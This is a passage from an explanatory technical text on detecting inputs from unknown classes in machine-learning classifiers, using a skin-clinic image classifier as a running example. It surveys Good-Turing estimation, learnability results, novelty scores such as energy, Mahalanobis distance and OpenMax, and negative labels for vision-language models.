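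The estimate also depends on how people label cases. If doctors file every odd case under "other", the records contain few diagnoses that appear only once, and the estimate is too low. If they spell one disease in several ways, the misspellings count as new diseases.

The estimate can also be off by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of cases. For 10,000 cases, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. This worst case arises only when a large part of the population is still unseen. With 120 diagnoses seen once and 45 seen twice, the typical error is nearer 0.15 points.

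Estimates from small collections are much less stable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question fifteen times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur only once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is three in fifteen, or 20%. The true figure is 21%, but the estimate would have moved by almost seven points if one more or one fewer meaning had occurred only once. The paper's remedy pulls unstable estimates towards 50%, but here it raises the estimate only to 20.4%, so it doesn't make up for the shortage of data.

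An error of a few tenths of a point can still be large relative to a small share, and the refusal rule depends on this relative error. Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that no estimator keeps the relative error small for every population. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the Good-Turing estimate is accurate when the frequencies of rare kinds decline regularly, roughly as a power law. The clinic would have to assume that the frequencies of its diseases follow such a pattern.

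### A hypothesis nobody can state

The Good-Turing estimate gives a probability to "something new" without describing it. Philosophers of science face the same problem when all current theories might be false. Abner Shimony, in *Scientific Inference* (1970), discussed the *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that none of the theories under consideration is true. A scientist might guess how probable that is. But Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence, and the catch-all makes no definite prediction, so nobody can say how probable the evidence would be if it were true.

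In the clinic, π is the probability of the catch-all and h is the missing prediction. Good and Turing's method helps with π but, on its own, does not help with h.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They keep the catch-all in the calculation but give it a set of possible probabilities, because no single number is justified. When someone states a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios among the old theories unchanged. Suppose, to simplify, that a doctor gives 60% to a mole, 30% to a melanoma and 10% to anything else, and then learns that Merkel cell carcinoma exists. The doctor might move 4 of the 10 percentage points to the new disease, leaving a mole twice as probable as a melanoma.

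The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reached a similar rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), starting from assumptions about how a rational person's choices should change as they become aware of new possibilities. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), they extended the theory to people who expect surprises, whose choices reveal how likely they think they are to meet something they can't yet imagine and what value they place on it. A hospital manager who pays for a specialist to review unusual cases reveals something about both. But the theory only makes the manager's choices consistent, so the manager can still be badly wrong about how often new diseases appear.

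Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality doesn't always require keeping the old ratios between probabilities. For example, pathologists took the childhood tumours now named after Spitz out of "melanoma", not out of "anything else", so melanoma in its new, narrower sense had to become less probable relative to a mole.

All of these proposals concern how to revise beliefs once somebody has named the new class. A classifier has to decide before that.

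### What rare cases look like

Diagnoses that occur only once in the records offer some evidence about what new diagnoses look like. Suppose the records contain 120 such cases and the next patient has a new diagnosis. That diagnosis will also have occurred only once, and if the cases came in random order, only its position distinguishes the new case from the other 120. The 120 cases are therefore a small sample of new diagnoses.

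Xie and colleagues turn this into a test. They score each case by how closely it resembles the diagnoses that occur at least twice. If only 5 of the 120 once-only cases score as high as the new photograph, the test gives (5 + 1)/10,001, or 0.06%. A system that ruled out a new diagnosis at this level would wrongly do so in at most 0.06% of all cases. Because new diagnoses make up only 1.2% of cases, that could still mean missing one in twenty of them.

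They used the test in a program that lists candidate labels and adds "new label" when it can't rule out a label it hasn't seen. On photographs of celebrities, they wanted the list to contain the right answer 80% of the time. The standard method fell short when it had few photographs to learn from, because many of the people it had to identify were new to it. Their method met the target at every sample size. But in a simulation where new labels made up only about 0.6% of cases, the program never added "new label", so it missed all of them. A guarantee that holds only on average allows this whenever unknown classes are rarer than the permitted errors.

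A simpler approach is to apply the Good-Turing estimate to part of the population. If 1,000 of the 10,000 growths are pink, and 30 of those have a diagnosis that appears only once in the records, the chance that the next pink growth has a new diagnosis is about 3%. The other 9,000 growths include 90 once-only diagnoses, so the chance for them is about 1%. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that such estimates improve with more data at the same rate as the ordinary one, but the designer must choose the group in advance. Searching the records for the group with the most once-only cases will overestimate the chance.

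### When detection can be learned

Many training sets contain only common classes. To find out what a detector can learn from them, theorists first list the situations it might face. Each situation consists of a distribution of known inputs and a distribution of unknown inputs, and the learning method sees examples only of the known ones. Listing more situations weakens the assumption about what the detector will face. Detection is *learnable* if a single method's expected error approaches the lowest possible value in every listed situation as the number of examples grows.

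Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that detection is not learnable if the list contains every possible situation. One obstacle is overlap between known and unknown classes. Some photographs might show either a melanoma or an unknown disease, and the best decision about them depends on how common that disease is. The training examples look the same whether the disease accounts for none of the clinic's cases or half of them. An estimate of the disease's share of cases can therefore be useful for more than setting a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that a builder who knows the share can sometimes learn to detect unknown inputs despite overlap.

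Assuming that known and unknown inputs never coincide is not enough either. Fang and colleagues showed that, under this assumption alone, a fully connected neural network (a standard basic design) can learn detection only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition in principle, but a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, so the guarantee might require an impossible number of examples.

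Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a more flexible model would not help. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the known ones spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another situation, the known inputs avoid one very narrow gap in that range, and all the unknown inputs sit at a single point inside the gap. If the gap is narrow enough, a finite set of examples will probably look the same in both situations. Because the gap could be anywhere, a method that accepts most points between 0 and 1 will accept the unknown point for some positions of the gap. A method that refuses most of them will refuse known inputs when there is no gap.

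They show that for every method there is a situation in which the expected error is at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of unknown inputs and each refused known input or accepted unknown input counts as one error. If π is 1.2%, this minimum is 1.19%. A system that accepted everything would have an error of 1.2%, so in the worst case detection barely reduces the error.

### The cautious learner

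A system can learn to detect unknown inputs if every unknown input is more than some fixed distance from every known one, and the builder knows that distance. The system accepts an input within that distance of a training example and refuses all others. As long as the assumption holds, it never accepts an unknown input. It also refuses known inputs that are too far from any training example, but this happens less often as examples accumulate.

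Garov and Chaudhuri derive this from a more general procedure. Their cautious learner considers every situation on the builder's list that could have produced the training examples, and it accepts an input only if none of those situations would make the input unknown. If the builder assumes only that known and unknown inputs never coincide, the learner accepts only exact copies of its training examples. Each further assumption removes some situations from the list and lets the learner accept more inputs.

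Caution can require an enormous amount of data. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the region of known inputs into small cubes and requires an example in every cube that matters. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap and each input consists of two measurements, there are at most 800 cubes. About 900,000 examples are then enough to bring the error below 1% with 99% probability. With ten measurements, the maximum rises to about 10¹⁸ cubes. Real photographs probably fill only a small part of that space, so fewer examples might be enough, but the theorem doesn't give a number.

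A smoothness assumption can replace the gap. A distribution is smooth here if its density can't change by more than a known amount over a short distance. If the density of known inputs is smooth and no unknown input coincides with them, that density must fall towards zero near the unknown inputs, so the system can safely accept inputs where examples are dense. If instead the density of unknown inputs is smooth, few of them can lie close to a known input, so the system can accept inputs in a small neighbourhood around each example. The builder must know how smooth the density is, and the training data can't confirm this for classes they don't contain.

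Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. It applies when the list of situations is so varied that it allows every division into known and unknown for some arbitrarily large sets of inputs, and the builder has no idea how probability is distributed within each group. Under these conditions, no number of training examples fixed in advance can guarantee an expected error below π or (1 − π)/2, whichever is smaller. When π, the unknown share, is under a third, it is the smaller figure and equals the error of a system that never refuses. The proof takes three times as many inputs as there are training examples and randomly makes two thirds of them known and one third unknown, so the examples provide no information about the inputs that were not among them.

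This theorem still applies even when the gap is fixed, unless the builder can also limit how far the known inputs spread. Without that limit, the cautious learner will still succeed eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

All these results describe the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on standard tests because real data are easier than that. Unknown inputs that closely resemble known ones are still hard to detect, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether they can feasibly be detected.

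### Choosing a distribution for the unknown

A designer can also assume a particular distribution for unknown inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) assumes that they are spread evenly over the space of measurements. The likelihood ratio is then a constant divided by the density of known inputs, so the best detector refuses inputs from regions where known ones are rare.

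Whether unknown cases are spread evenly depends on what is measured. Suppose unknown growths can be up to 20 mm across. If their diameters are spread evenly, half of them are wider than 10 mm, but if their areas are spread evenly, three quarters are. A designer who records area will therefore build a different detector from one who records diameter, although both made the same apparently neutral assumption.

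*Mining the Shadows* (2026) makes the more specific assumption that an unknown input shares the detailed features of one known class but lacks the broader features that related classes have in common. This might suit a cloud that looks like a sheep, but it suits a fox less well because a fox shares some details with dogs and a general build with many other mammals. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that different assumptions about the unknown distribution lead to different ways of transforming a network's features for detection.

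### Assumptions to write down

A builder who adds refusal for unknown classes has made most of the following assumptions, whether or not anyone recorded them.

- The records used to estimate the unknown share resemble the cases to come. A reviewer can make the estimate from the first half of the records and compare it with the share of new diagnoses that actually appeared soon afterwards. It is also worth asking whether anyone removed rare cases before counting.
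- The diagnoses are equally fine throughout. The reviewer should read the once-only entries, which are few enough to check by hand, and look for misspellings and for diseases hidden under "other".
- The refusal threshold is still reasonable if the share is wrong. The builder should state a range and calculate the threshold at both ends.
- Unknown inputs keep a minimum distance from known ones. The builder should give the distance and the measurements that define it. A single photograph of an unlisted disease that lies closer than this to a known case disproves the assumption, and a dermatologist may be able to supply one.
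- The training examples cover the known classes well enough for a cautious system to be useful. Unpigmented moles are a good test, since a system with few examples of them may refuse them all.
- Unknown inputs follow the distribution the detector implies. If the builder never chose one, the reviewer can ask which distribution would make this detector the best possible, and whether real unlisted diseases look anything like that.
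- Every case is either known or unknown. The child's tumour breaks this assumption, and the records won't reveal it, because a pathologist who files the tumour under "melanoma" adds one more example to a common class.

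## Choosing a score that detects unfamiliar inputs

The rule for refusing inputs from unknown classes requires a likelihood ratio, which ordinary classifiers don't calculate. Builders instead compute a *novelty score* from the input, which should be high when the input belongs to no known class. The system refuses when the score passes a threshold. Each novelty score works well only if unknown inputs differ from known ones in a particular way, so choosing a score means making an assumption about classes nobody has seen.

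Two measures of success recur below. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The miss rate is the share of unknown inputs that still get a label when the threshold is set to label 95% of known inputs.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest method is to refuse when the highest class probability is low. It assumes that a classifier given an unknown input will spread probability across the known labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline for neural networks in 2016, and Li and colleagues note that it still rivals much more elaborate methods.

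The softmax function discards the overall level of the raw scores, and some of the alternatives put it back. One uses the highest raw score. Another uses the *energy*,

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where zₖ is the raw score of label k. The energy is high when every label has a low score. The table compares the three for a classifier with two labels.

| Raw scores for mole and melanoma | Highest probability | Highest raw score | Energy |
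|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 95% | 5 | −5.05 |
| −5 and −8 | 95% | −5 | 4.95 |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 5 | −5.69 |

The highest probability doesn't distinguish the first two photographs, but the other two scores identify the second as unfamiliar. The third photograph fits both labels well, yet it ranks as the least familiar of the three by highest probability and the most familiar by energy. For these three photographs, energy distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, as a novelty score should.

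Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such numbers, though, because it rewards only the probabilities. A network can still give an unknown input high scores for every class. The case for these scores is empirical. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, cite earlier findings that unknown inputs tend to produce smaller features than known ones. When they replaced the highest probability with the highest raw score, keeping the same improved training, the average AUROC over six standard tests rose from 0.928 to 0.946.

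Whether the change helps depends on the unknown inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests of 14 networks on photographs of textures, the change lowered the average miss rate from 60% to 49%. When the unknown classes were closer to the known ones, it raised the miss rate of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 77% to 80%.

### Distance from the known classes

Another family of scores uses the network's features. If known inputs form a cluster for each class, an input far from every cluster probably belongs to none. The usual measure is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

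d = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ),

where f is the input's list of features, μₖ is the average list for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

For features that vary independently, the formula expresses each difference in standard deviations, squares it and adds up the results. Suppose the raggedness of a growth's border has a standard deviation of 1 and its size has a standard deviation of 10. A growth that differs from the average mole only in size, by 5 units, has a squared distance of 0.25, while a 5-unit difference in raggedness alone gives 25. The matrix also accounts for correlations between features, so if large moles are usually dark, a large pale one counts as unusual even when neither its size nor its colour is unusual alone.

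### Open space and OpenMax

An ordinary classifier sets no limit on how far an input can be from the training examples and still receive their label. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. If it is trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds, it labels everything on the dogs' side of the plane "dog", including a raccoon far from any dog in the training set.

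They called the region far from all training data *open space*, and defined *open-space risk* as the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies in it:

R = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the system answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, O is open space, and S is a large ball containing both the open space and the training examples. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later version that makes "far" precise by counting an input as in open space if it is more than a fixed distance from every training example.

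Suppose each input is one number, dogs fill the range from 2 to 4, and "far" means more than 1 away from that range. Open space is then everything below 1 or above 5. A classifier that answers "dog" for everything from 0 up to the edge of the ball at 100 has an open-space risk of 96%. If it answers "dog" only from 0 to 6, the risk falls to 33%.

A system could reduce open-space risk to zero by never answering "dog", so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of that risk and a multiple of the error on training data. Their program adds a second plane parallel to the first and answers "dog" only between the two. This removes much of the open space, but the region between the planes still extends infinitely in every direction parallel to them.

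Open-space risk measures volume, not how often unknown inputs occur. Scheirer and colleagues defend this with the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. As with any assumption of an even spread, the result depends on which measurements are used. For example, recording a growth's area instead of its diameter changes the volumes. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possible definition of the risk.

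Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, carried the idea over to neural networks. Their method, OpenMax, uses the whole list of raw scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for great white sharks and other large fish, so each class has a typical pattern. An unfamiliar image may get a high score for "hammerhead" without the rest of the pattern. The method has five steps:

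1. For each class, average the lists of raw scores from the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull curve, a standard distribution for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve converts any distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest raw scores. Multiply the outlier probability for each by a factor that falls with its rank, from 0.9 for the first to 0 for the tenth.
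4. Remove that fraction of each class's score and add what was removed to the score of a new label, "unknown".
5. Apply the softmax function to all the scores. Refuse if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The printed algorithm uses one minus the outlier probability in step 3, which would penalise the images closest to the average. The paper's text describes the version given here.)

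A network with 1,000 labels might give an image a score of 10 for "baseball" and 0 for every other label. Softmax then gives "baseball" a probability of 96%. If the image is an outlier for baseballs with probability 0.9, OpenMax moves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score to "unknown", so "baseball" has 1.9 and "unknown" has 8.1. The probability of "unknown" is then 77%, and the system refuses to classify the image. If the outlier probability is 0.1 instead, the probability of "baseball" is 90%.

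Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which researchers had built to get confident labels even though people can't recognise anything in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (about 4% of the total) than a method that rejected images whose highest class probability fell below the best threshold. Including the fooling images somewhat exaggerates OpenMax's advantage, because the method handles them especially well and few builders will encounter them.

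They proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only as measured in the space of raw scores. An unknown input whose scores resemble those of a known class still gets that class's label, and they say the method will probably not reject an unknown class that is a close variant of a known one, such as another kind of shark. OpenMax also rejects some images that fit the label set. It rejected a photograph that ImageNet labels as an agama, a kind of lizard, because the photograph also contained a jeep, and having two applicable labels made the pattern of scores unusual. When the image was cropped to show one object at a time, OpenMax accepted each.

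### Disagreement between networks

Builders often distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity and remains even with more training data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Epistemic uncertainty looks like the better sign of novelty, and one way to measure it is with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task.

The calculation uses entropy, which is zero when a network is certain and one bit when it divides its probability equally between two labels. The entropy of the networks' average answer is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the part due to ambiguity, and what remains is disagreement:

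disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the entropies.

If two networks both give an out-of-focus mole 50% for each label, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the average entropy is 1 bit, and there is no disagreement. If one network gives another photograph 99% for "mole" and the other gives it 99% for "melanoma", the total is still 1 bit, but the average entropy is only 0.08, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.92. The system can request a sharper photograph of the first patient and treat the second case as possibly new. But it gets no warning if both networks give a Merkel cell carcinoma 99% for "melanoma".

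Li and colleagues object that disagreement between networks concerns which known label is right. They argue that with unlimited data on known classes, the networks would stop disagreeing, even though unknown inputs would still exist. They tested this by fitting a final layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimating the uncertainty in its parameters. As the training set grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single network.

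The adjustable part in that test was just a single linear layer. More flexible networks might keep disagreeing about inputs unlike their training data, since no amount of data on moles and melanomas determines the answer for a photograph of something else. The objection still shows that a builder can't count on disagreement to persist as data accumulate.

In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the parameters of copies of a network and compared the copies' average answer with the original network's. On their data, the answer changed more for known inputs than for unknown ones, the reverse of what one might expect, so their system refuses when the change is small. They chose the threshold using a fifth of the examples from the unknown classes, which a builder wouldn't normally have. When unknown inputs closely resembled known ones, their scores overlapped.

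### Models of what known inputs look like

A *density model* learns from unlabelled known inputs how probable each possible input is, and the system refuses improbable ones. The model estimates only f, the denominator of the likelihood ratio h/f, although this approach seems more direct than using a classifier to detect novelty. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which a better estimate of f makes detection worse.

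Suppose known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true model of the known inputs gives higher unfamiliarity scores to inputs farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives higher scores to larger numbers. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible, because the unknown inputs happen to lie to the right of the known ones.

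The same thing happened with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each class in the features of a network trained on ImageNet, which amounts to the model behind the Mahalanobis distance. As they replaced the fitted covariance matrix with a cruder one, the model described known images steadily worse but detected unknown ones steadily better.

Fine detail can also make a density model's scores misleading. If half the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, each dog breed is a hundredth as common as each cat breed. A model that learns the breeds will rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat, although both belong to known classes. Someone therefore has to choose which differences matter before the density can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

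Some researchers look for *typical* inputs instead of probable ones. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable input has every measurement at 0, but such an input would be very unusual because almost all inputs lie at a distance of about 100 from that point. Li and colleagues reply that someone still has to choose the test for typicality. The all-zero input, for example, is very unusual in its distance from the centre but has an ordinary average.

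Image generators can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing noise from them, on ImageNet. It detected photographs of plants and animals from outside ImageNet fairly well but failed completely on textures, which it could often restore accurately from noisy versions despite never training on them. *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes generative methods as computationally demanding, and as unreliable when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes.

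### Training on examples of the unknown

The scores so far use only known inputs. *Outlier exposure* adds a collection of other images to the training set and penalises the network for being confident about them. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, give the quantity that training minimises as

average loss on known inputs + λ × average H(p, U) on outliers,

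where H is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities p and equal probabilities U, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. With two labels, H is 0.69 when the network answers 50% and 50%, and 2.31 when it answers 99% and 1%.

Diers and Pigorsch propose a variant that takes less computation and leaves the classifier unchanged. They train a second program to separate the classifier's probabilities on known images from its probabilities on photographs of food, and report that it also detects images from other unrelated collections. But the second program receives only the probabilities, so however much it trains on food, it cannot distinguish an unknown image from a typical truck if the classifier gives both the same 99%.

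In Li and colleagues' test, outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of unknown images but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The network also lost some accuracy on ordinary known images and more on altered ones.

An explicit "other" class uses the same kind of data but gives the outliers their own label. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, distinguish "known unknown" classes, for which the builder has counterexamples, from "unknown unknown" classes, about which the training data contain no information. An "other" class handles known unknowns directly, but it helps with unknown unknowns only to the extent that they resemble the known ones. For example, training on cups taught a network to set aside bottles but not hamsters.

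Li and colleagues still call this the most natural repair, provided the examples represent the inputs the system will receive. A clinic is better placed than most to meet that condition, because the diagnoses that appear only once in its records probably resemble the next unlisted disease much more closely than photographs of food do.

Inputs collected while the system is in use can help too. Narasimhan and colleagues propose a method that learns from a mixture of known and unknown inputs. The reason this can work is that if π is the unknown share and g is the likelihood ratio, an input is

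(1 − π) + πg

times as common among incoming cases as among known ones. A builder could train a second classifier to tell incoming photographs from training photographs, use its answers to estimate this number, and solve for g.

This approach estimates the right quantity, but it is very sensitive to error when the unknown share is small. At the clinic's earlier threshold (a ratio of about 2.6, with an unknown share of 1.2%), a photograph is only 1.9% more common among incoming cases than in the training set. Given equal numbers from each source, the second classifier would have to distinguish a probability of 50.5% from 50%. A new camera would produce a far larger difference, which the system would wrongly flag as a new disease.

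### Better classifiers and better detectors

Researchers reported large gains over the highest class probability for many of these methods. Vaze and colleagues found that much of the gain could come from training the ordinary classifier better. Across standard tests with small images, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones was 0.95. Longer training, more varied images and similar improvements raised the AUROC of the highest class probability from 0.577 to 0.827 on the hardest of these tests. The ordinary classifier slightly outperformed the best specialised methods on average when they used its highest raw score instead of its highest probability.

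Their explanation relies on calibration. A classifier that generalises better should also have more accurate probabilities, which should make its low confidence a better warning that an input is unfamiliar. The argument is informal, because accurate probabilities on known inputs don't guarantee low confidence on unknown ones.

The relationship was weaker on a larger test, where networks of many designs had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 unknown classes far from the known ones in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts, and another 1,000 close to them. The correlation was 0.63 for the distant classes and 0.88 for the close ones, although it was almost perfect among ResNets.

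They also built tests from collections of birds, cars and aircraft. People had marked each bird photograph for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill, so the researchers could choose unknown species that shared either many or few attributes with the known ones. The highest raw score had an AUROC of 0.883 for the less similar birds and 0.793 for the more similar ones. On ImageNet, choosing unknown classes that resembled the known ones reduced the AUROC by five or six points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown classes reduced it by less than one.

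Li and colleagues later compared 54 networks and found that detection improved almost linearly with accuracy, but only until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, detection varied much more among equally accurate networks, and much of the difference came from the data used in earlier training. Improving accuracy is therefore a sensible first step for a builder with a mediocre classifier, but accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between good ones.

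### The objection to all these scores

Li and colleagues argue that most of this work measures the wrong thing. Scores from a classifier's outputs measure its uncertainty about which known label to give, and scores from its features measure how unusual those features are, but neither measures whether the input belongs to a known class.

A network trained to recognise cats, aeroplanes and trucks did so with about 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, its features for them overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing. The training task didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so a better distance formula couldn't recover that information from its features.

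Confidence failed in a similar way. A small network that had learned only cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Li and colleagues tested 14 larger networks that label ImageNet's classes on three collections of unknown images. With the highest class probability as the score, the networks labelled 66.5% of unknown images on average when they labelled 95% of known ones. With the highest raw score, energy or entropy instead, they still labelled more than 60% of unknown images.

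They also found that distances work less well when they include features that do not help separate known inputs from unknown ones. Suppose a network has 100 independent features and an unknown class differs from a known one by three standard deviations in just one of them. With that feature alone, the AUROC would be about 0.97. The squared distance over all 100 features averages 100 for known inputs, with a standard deviation of 14, and 109 for unknown ones. The AUROC falls to about 0.67 because random variation in the other 99 features obscures the difference.

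Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by an average of more than ten points by using examples of the unknown images to choose the most useful feature directions. But the best directions for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others, so a builder who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can't choose the best directions in advance.

Some of the evidence does not bear on refusal. Li and colleagues tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the model labeled 95% of its usual sentence pairs, it also labeled at least 95% of pairs from a new source, image captions. They count this as a failure of detection. But the same three relations apply to captions, so refusing those pairs would mean refusing inputs the model has labels for.

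### What broad pretraining changes

One reply to the objection is that networks no longer have to learn everything from the known classes. A network first trained on a large and varied collection of images has probably learned to tell dogs from cats, even if its final task doesn't involve dogs. Li and colleagues accept that this helps. The table gives the miss rates, when 95% of known images are labelled, for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and for DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on images from across the internet.

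| Unknown images | ResNet-50, highest probability | ResNet-50, highest raw score | DINOv2, highest probability | DINOv2, highest raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet categories | 77% | 80% | 56% | 45% |
| Textures | 66% | 54% | 48% | 34% |

The larger network still missed at least a third of the unknown images. To find out how much any score could achieve with the network's features, Li and colleagues trained a detector on both known and unknown images. Even with examples of the unknown, which no builder would have, the detector fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on the other ImageNet categories. They call that error irreducible, but their detector was linear, and a more flexible one might find differences that it missed. The best practical score did considerably worse than the trained detector, so the more urgent problem is finding the useful features without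 examples of the unknown.

Pretraining can also make the test easier than it looks. The biggest improvements in detection came from networks whose pretraining had included the "unknown" categories. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same with one of their networks. This overlap is useful in practice, since a system pretrained on raccoons is better at refusing to call them dogs. But the improvements are little evidence that a system would detect a disease missing from every training collection.

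Another reply is to combine scores, as the refusal rule suggests. Li and colleagues added a confidence score to a distance score. This improved detection of textures for some networks but showed no clear advantage on the other two collections. Combining scores doesn't help if the network gives dogs the same features as cats, because both scores are then wrong.

The size of the problem also depends on the test. Vaze and colleagues' plain classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993 when it learned six handwritten digits and had to reject the other four. A simple score may be enough when the unknown inputs are that distinct from the known ones.

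### Comparing pictures with words

Much recent work uses *vision-language models*, which learn from pictures paired with captions. The best known, CLIP, learned from 400 million such pairs, according to *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. A builder can then classify an image by comparing its list with the lists for the label names. This requires no training on the known classes, as *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out.

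The simplest detector of this type refuses when the image matches none of the label names well. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside methods that use negated descriptions and methods that add *negative labels*, names of things outside the label set. An influential version of the last idea, NegLabel, computes

known share = Σ exp(s/τ) over known labels / Σ exp(s/τ) over all labels,

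where s is the similarity between the image and a label's name and τ is a small constant. The system refuses when the known share is low.

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "mole", 0.24 to "melanoma" and 0.28 to the negative label "eczema", and τ is 0.01. With only the known labels, the system would call it a mole with 73% probability. With "eczema" included, the known labels together get only 6%, and the system refuses. The negative labels act as an "other" class defined by words instead of training images, so the builder can cover thousands of possibilities without collecting pictures of them.

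The negative labels still have to be well chosen. NegLabel picks names that are unlike the known labels. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to propose negative labels, then discards those too similar to known classes. Such filtering protects known inputs from refusal, but in the clinic it might discard the name the clinic most needs, "Merkel cell carcinoma", for being too close to "melanoma". *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that generates candidate names from the image itself but often fails when there are many known classes. It also describes a method that adjusts the negative labels to incoming images, because the chosen labels may not match the unknown inputs met in use.

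All of these detectors also depend on the model matching the picture to the right word. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 vision-language models recognise 560 concepts, using 30,752 images and a harder subset of 14,285. Every model did worse on the harder subset. Newer models weren't always better, and a model with a higher overall score could still be worse in some of the seven categories. The test didn't measure refusal, but a negative label doesn't help if the model can't recognise the concept it names. A builder should therefore test even the latest model on the particular subject before relying on it.

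### Matching the score to the assumption

The table lists what each score requires. A builder who can't justify a score's entry in the first column has no good reason to expect that score to work.

| Assumption about unknown inputs | Suitable score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| They leave the classifier torn between known labels | Highest class probability | A dog that the classifier confidently labels "truck" |
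| They match every known label weakly | Highest raw score or energy | An unknown class that shares the features of a known one |
| They lie far from every known class in the network's features | Mahalanobis distance or OpenMax | Differences the network never learned, or many irrelevant features |
| Separately trained networks answer differently on them | Ensemble disagreement | Networks that all make the same mistake |
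| They spread evenly over the chosen measurements | Density model | Rare but known inputs, such as an uncommon breed |
| They resemble examples the builder can collect | "Other" class or outlier exposure | An unknown class unlike the examples |
| Someone can name likely candidates, and the model recognises them | Vision-language model with negative labels | A specialised or unnamed class |
| They are common among incoming cases, and nothing else has changed | Comparison of incoming cases with training data | A new camera |

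For the skin clinic, a reasonable starting point is an accurate, broadly pretrained classifier that uses its highest raw score to detect novelty. The clinic can then use its own rare cases to train an "other" class, holding some whole diagnoses out of training to test whether that class catches diseases absent from the training data. The clinic should keep the highest class probability as a separate measure of ambiguity, so that staff know which patients need another photograph.

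## Finding where a learned concept could mean two things

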